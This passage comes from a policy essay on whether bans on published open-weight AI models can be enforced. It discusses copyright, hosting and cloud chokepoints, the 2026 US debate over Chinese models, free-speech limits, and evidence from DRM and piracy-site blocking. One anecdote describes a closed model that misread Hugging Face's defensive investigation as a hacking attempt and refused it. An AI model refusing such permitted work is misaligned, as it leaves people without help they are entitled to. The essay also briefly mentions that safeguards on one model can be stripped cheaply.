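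Doubts about whether copyright covers weights also weaken licences. Open-source licences rely on copyright, which binds everyone. They permit copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks the conditions loses the permission and becomes an infringer. If weights have no copyright, nobody needs that permission, and a licence can bind only the people who agreed to it as a contract. Henderson and Lemley point out that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, so a later user may never have agreed to the original terms.

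The same doubt affects encrypted weights. A developer that sends them only to approved servers, as Google does with Gemini, has a lock. But section 1201 covers only locks on copyrighted works, so if the weights aren't copyrighted, the developer might have to rely on trade-secret law and its contracts with customers.

R1's licence wouldn't help a government stop people from running the model, even if it were enforceable. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, share and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. When someone copies a film illegally, the studio and the police can both want to stop it. But DeepSeek, the only company that could own the copyright in R1, lets people run the model, and the government that might want to stop them doesn't own the copyright.

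### Companies a law can reach

A law against running R1 could apply to everyone, but officials can't inspect every computer, so they would focus on the smaller number of companies that host the model's files, rent out computing power, build products on the model, or make chips.

US copyright owners can get infringing files removed from a website by sending the site a notice. Nobody can send such a notice for R1, so a government would need a new rule ordering sites such as Hugging Face to remove it. A site could find exact copies by their hashes and use fingerprint tests on the rest, and its staff would have time to check doubtful cases. People could still share the files directly with each other.

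Cloud companies are a better place to intervene for models as large as K3, because few people own enough accelerators to run them. Business users are the easiest to reach because they have addresses, auditors and contracts to lose, and most will obey a clear rule. A duty on chip makers would reach machines in private hands, but it would cover only new ones, and recognising a model would still be difficult.

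In *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay, the software developer Dries Buytaert argues for dividing legal duties roughly so that developers answer for testing and the decision to publish, distributors for showing where a model came from, companies for what their products can do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences and bars can be liable for serving drunk customers. The comparison works well for accidents and careless products, but these duties offer less protection against someone who runs R1 alone, because no distributor or company can then intervene.

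Control over a closed model is much more direct. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched the models off for every customer. DeepSeek couldn't do the same with R1, even if every government ordered it to. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

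### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Several of these options came up in Washington in 2026 because of Kimi K3. Moonshot introduced the model on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. K3 scored close to the best American models and cost far less to use.

Officials had already considered restrictions the year before, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Colleagues who wanted to avoid burdening industry stopped all of them, but K3 revived the idea. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes further proposals from that summer. The measures would have affected different people:

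| Measure that officials considered | Who would have had to respond |
|---|---|
| Adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist | US companies that deal with those developers |
| A warning from security agencies | Nobody, though cautious companies might stop using the models |
| Liability for security breaches | US companies that host Chinese models |
| Supply-chain rules | US companies that use the models |
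| Emergency economic powers | Parties to commercial transactions involving the models |
| A ban in government systems | Government agencies |

All of these depend on Americans who do business openly. Some also assume a relationship between the user and the developer, which published weights don't require. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

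Zhipu's case also suggests that blacklisting a developer has limited effect on its published models. The company, also known as Z.ai, is on the Entity List, but anyone can still download its weights. In July 2026, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, Hugging Face had first tried a closed American model, which misclassified the request as a hacking attempt and refused it. A strict ban would have deprived Hugging Face of this defensive tool.

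Industry opposed the restrictions. In late July, 179 companies sent officials a letter asking them to keep open models available, with "proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later, and the number of signatories passed 230. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

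Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement on the company's website, chief executive Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open weights. He wrote that stopping US businesses from using them would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Instead, he proposed keeping powerful chips out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models for dangers before release, whether open or closed.

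The letter's signatories suggested that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, a question that matters for any block. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely in biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine could take years to develop and distribute.

His measures would mostly affect models that developers haven't trained or published yet, and the chip controls have also had problems. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department wasn't enforcing an earlier rule on worldwide access to AI chips and hadn't published the promised replacement. That may have let Chinese companies obtain the chips through operations outside China.

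The White House has not restricted published models. Its framework for reviewing powerful models is voluntary and covers closed ones. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government still hadn't put any developer on the Entity List over distillation.

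In November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the foreword, they compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect AI models to be harder to trace than equipment, because companies can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products. They also warn that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

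The chairs make 12 recommendations, which Smalley summarises in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and have companies list the models inside their products in an AI bill of materials. They also want an American programme to build competing open-weight models.

These proposals avoid much of the difficulty of recognising models. A federal contractor has a reason to declare which models it uses, since it could lose the contract for lying, and an auditor can take days to test a suspicious model. The proposals wouldn't stop an individual from running a Chinese model at home, but that isn't their main purpose.

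### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing or running a model could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

Governments and developers could both draw on *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 DRM case about a program that decrypted DVDs. The appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting the program online, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. A government could likewise argue that it wants to restrict what a model does. A developer could reply that a model's main output is text, so restricting its function means restricting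 what people can read.

The doubts about copyright might weaken the developer's constitutional case. If the training process, and not a person, sets the weights, it is harder to call them anybody's expression. But copyright and constitutional protection have different tests, and Henderson and Lemley note that the amount of human control each requires may differ. Readers and researchers may also have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

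A procurement ban is fairly safe legally, because a government has wide freedom to decide what its own agencies buy. A requirement to get permission before publishing weights is riskier, because US courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that state and local film censors had to act quickly, prove their case and allow a prompt decision by a judge. Similar protections for weights would slow down a regulator. That delay matters more after publication than before it, because people can download the model while the court is deciding.

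### What a few weeks of protection are worth

No law or block will stop everyone, so the value of enforcement depends on what it achieves when some people evade it. DRM offers unusually good evidence on this because sellers can count their sales.

Publishers add Denuvo to PC games to make copying and tampering harder. People have cracked it in many games, sometimes within days and sometimes after months. The researcher William Volckmann used this variation in timing to estimate how much a crack costs the publisher. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and December 2022, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024).

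Publishers seldom reveal weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player counts, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* explains. He then compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar uncracked games. The comparison is fair only if how soon a game is cracked doesn't depend on how well it would have sold anyway. Heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that neither price nor user ratings explained how quickly a crack appeared, which supports the method but doesn't rule out every other difference between the games.

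| When someone cracked the game | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| First week | About 20% |
| Sixth week | About 5% |
| Twelfth week | Close to zero |

For a game that would earn $10 million if it were never cracked, a crack in the first week would cost the publisher about $2 million, and one in the sixth week about $500,000. Delaying the crack by those five weeks would therefore save about $1.5 million. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks and lose almost nothing, since most sales come early and many players dislike the software.

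This is good evidence that imperfect protection can pay for itself when it starts on the first day of sale. A block on R1 could not have started that early. The danger from a model also doesn't follow the same pattern over time as sales. A capable model that nobody misuses in its first three months may do serious harm in its second year, when more people have the hardware to run it.

### Closing websites

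Legal action against pirate websites is more like a ban on published weights, because unencrypted copies are already circulating when it begins. In January 2012, US authorities shut down Megaupload, a large file-hosting service. Danaher and Smith (2014) estimated in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that film studios' digital revenue then rose by 6.5–8.5%. Pirated films remained available on other sites, but some people evidently found it easier to pay than to look for them.

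Blocking a single site can do very little. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012 and 19 more sites in 2013. Danaher, Smith and Telang found in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* that the first block didn't noticeably increase the use of legal services, because people moved to other pirate sites or got around the block. After the 2013 blocks, the affected users' visits to paid streaming services rose by roughly a tenth.

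If a government removed K3 from Hugging Face alone, the model's users might therefore move to another site. Acting against many hosts and cloud companies at once could discourage a good number of them. The people who gave up piracy had a legal alternative, and most businesses using K3 could also switch to another model. The studies provide much less evidence about people who want something that no legal service will sell them.

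### Would a ban stop the right people?

MacCarthy and Peng disagree about this. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes banning open-weight models as a category, but wants the government to test capable models, open or closed, and ban any that prove too dangerous. He argues that the tests would be ineffective without a ban.

He quotes AI reporter Tony Peng, who points out that people share published weights around the world within minutes. Peng objects that a US ban would therefore stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway.

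MacCarthy replies that this resembles the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them. Governments have banned guns anyway, and he thinks the public is much safer for it. They also ban copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, although some people still break those laws. He argues that bad actors would need to get dangerous weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. A ban would drive the models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them about as unattractive as stolen credit cards.

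Peng and MacCarthy both overstate their cases. Peng is wrong that a ban would affect only legitimate users, because some people with bad intentions are impatient, poor or unskilled. For a model like K3, losing access to American cloud companies would be a serious obstacle to them. Buying weights on a black market would also be risky, since the seller might be a police officer. But MacCarthy is wrong that bad actors would have to use a large website or cloud company. They can get weights from each other, and a model the size of EXAONE 4.0 32B runs on a laptop.

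His comparison with guns also has a weakness. Replacing a seized gun takes materials and skill, whereas copies of R1 are far easier to replace. Illegal films and images are a closer comparison because people can copy them too. Banning them is worthwhile even though some copies still circulate, because each viewing the ban prevents reduces the harm.

### The same 95% under different aims

A ban that stops 95% of people can be a great success or close to a failure, depending on its purpose. Suppose that 100,000 people would play a $50 game without paying, and that DRM stops 95,000 of them. If one in five of those buys the game instead, the publisher earns an extra 19,000 × $50 = $950,000. Stopping the other 5,000 would add only $50,000 at the same rate, so the publisher can ignore them.

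Now suppose that a government wants to prevent a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, which one successful attacker could cause. If n people would try to use a model for this, a ban deters a fraction d of them, and each of the others independently has a chance p of succeeding, then the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵈ⁾

With p at 2%, a ban that deters 95% gives these results:

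| People who would try | Chance of a catastrophe without the ban | People left after the ban | Chance with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50 | 64% |

A ban that some people evade can still reduce the risk of rare disasters. In an example with invented numbers, it would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 87% to 10% if there were 100 would-be attackers. With 1,000, a catastrophe would remain more likely than not even with the ban.

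The calculation overstates the ban's benefit, however, because it assumes that the people who give up are as dangerous as those who persist. The most capable attackers are probably the hardest to deter. Suppose that 95 of the 100 are amateurs with a 0.1% chance of success each, and the other five are experts with a 10% chance each. Without a ban, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁹⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 46%. If the ban deters all the amateurs and none of the experts, the chance falls to 41%, so deterring 95% of the people removes only about a tenth of the risk.

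Penalties for downloading a model make little difference to such experts, who are already willing to start a pandemic. A ban would help against them only if it took away something they couldn't easily replace, such as access to enough accelerators. It would help more if the model's main danger were turning amateurs into experts, because amateurs would then account for most of the risk. That is a serious possibility, and it would make MacCarthy's position much stronger.

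Many harms are less extreme and add up like lost sales. If a model helps thousands of people commit small frauds, stopping 95% of those people prevents most of the damage. For fraud, harassment and fake sexual images, the evidence from pirate sites is encouraging, and Peng's objection is weaker.

His objection hardly applies to the House chairs' main aim, which is to keep Chinese models out of American companies and infrastructure, so their proposals are meant to stop legitimate users. A rule that 95% of contractors obeyed would greatly reduce the country's dependence on those models, though one hidden model in a power grid's control system could still be a problem.

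A US ban may also miss people who live outside the United States. MacCarthy sees this as the real difficulty and proposes cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He thinks the US would have more influence if every developer had to pass safety tests before entering its market. Amodei also argues that testing must be global to work, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. China already makes developers submit their models to a regulator before offering them to the public, although the regulator checks mainly for forbidden content. An agreement could add safety tests to that process and stop a dangerous model before its developer published it. If testers found the danger only after publication, both governments could order their websites and cloud companies to drop the model, but they would still have to find everyone who had kept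 a copy.
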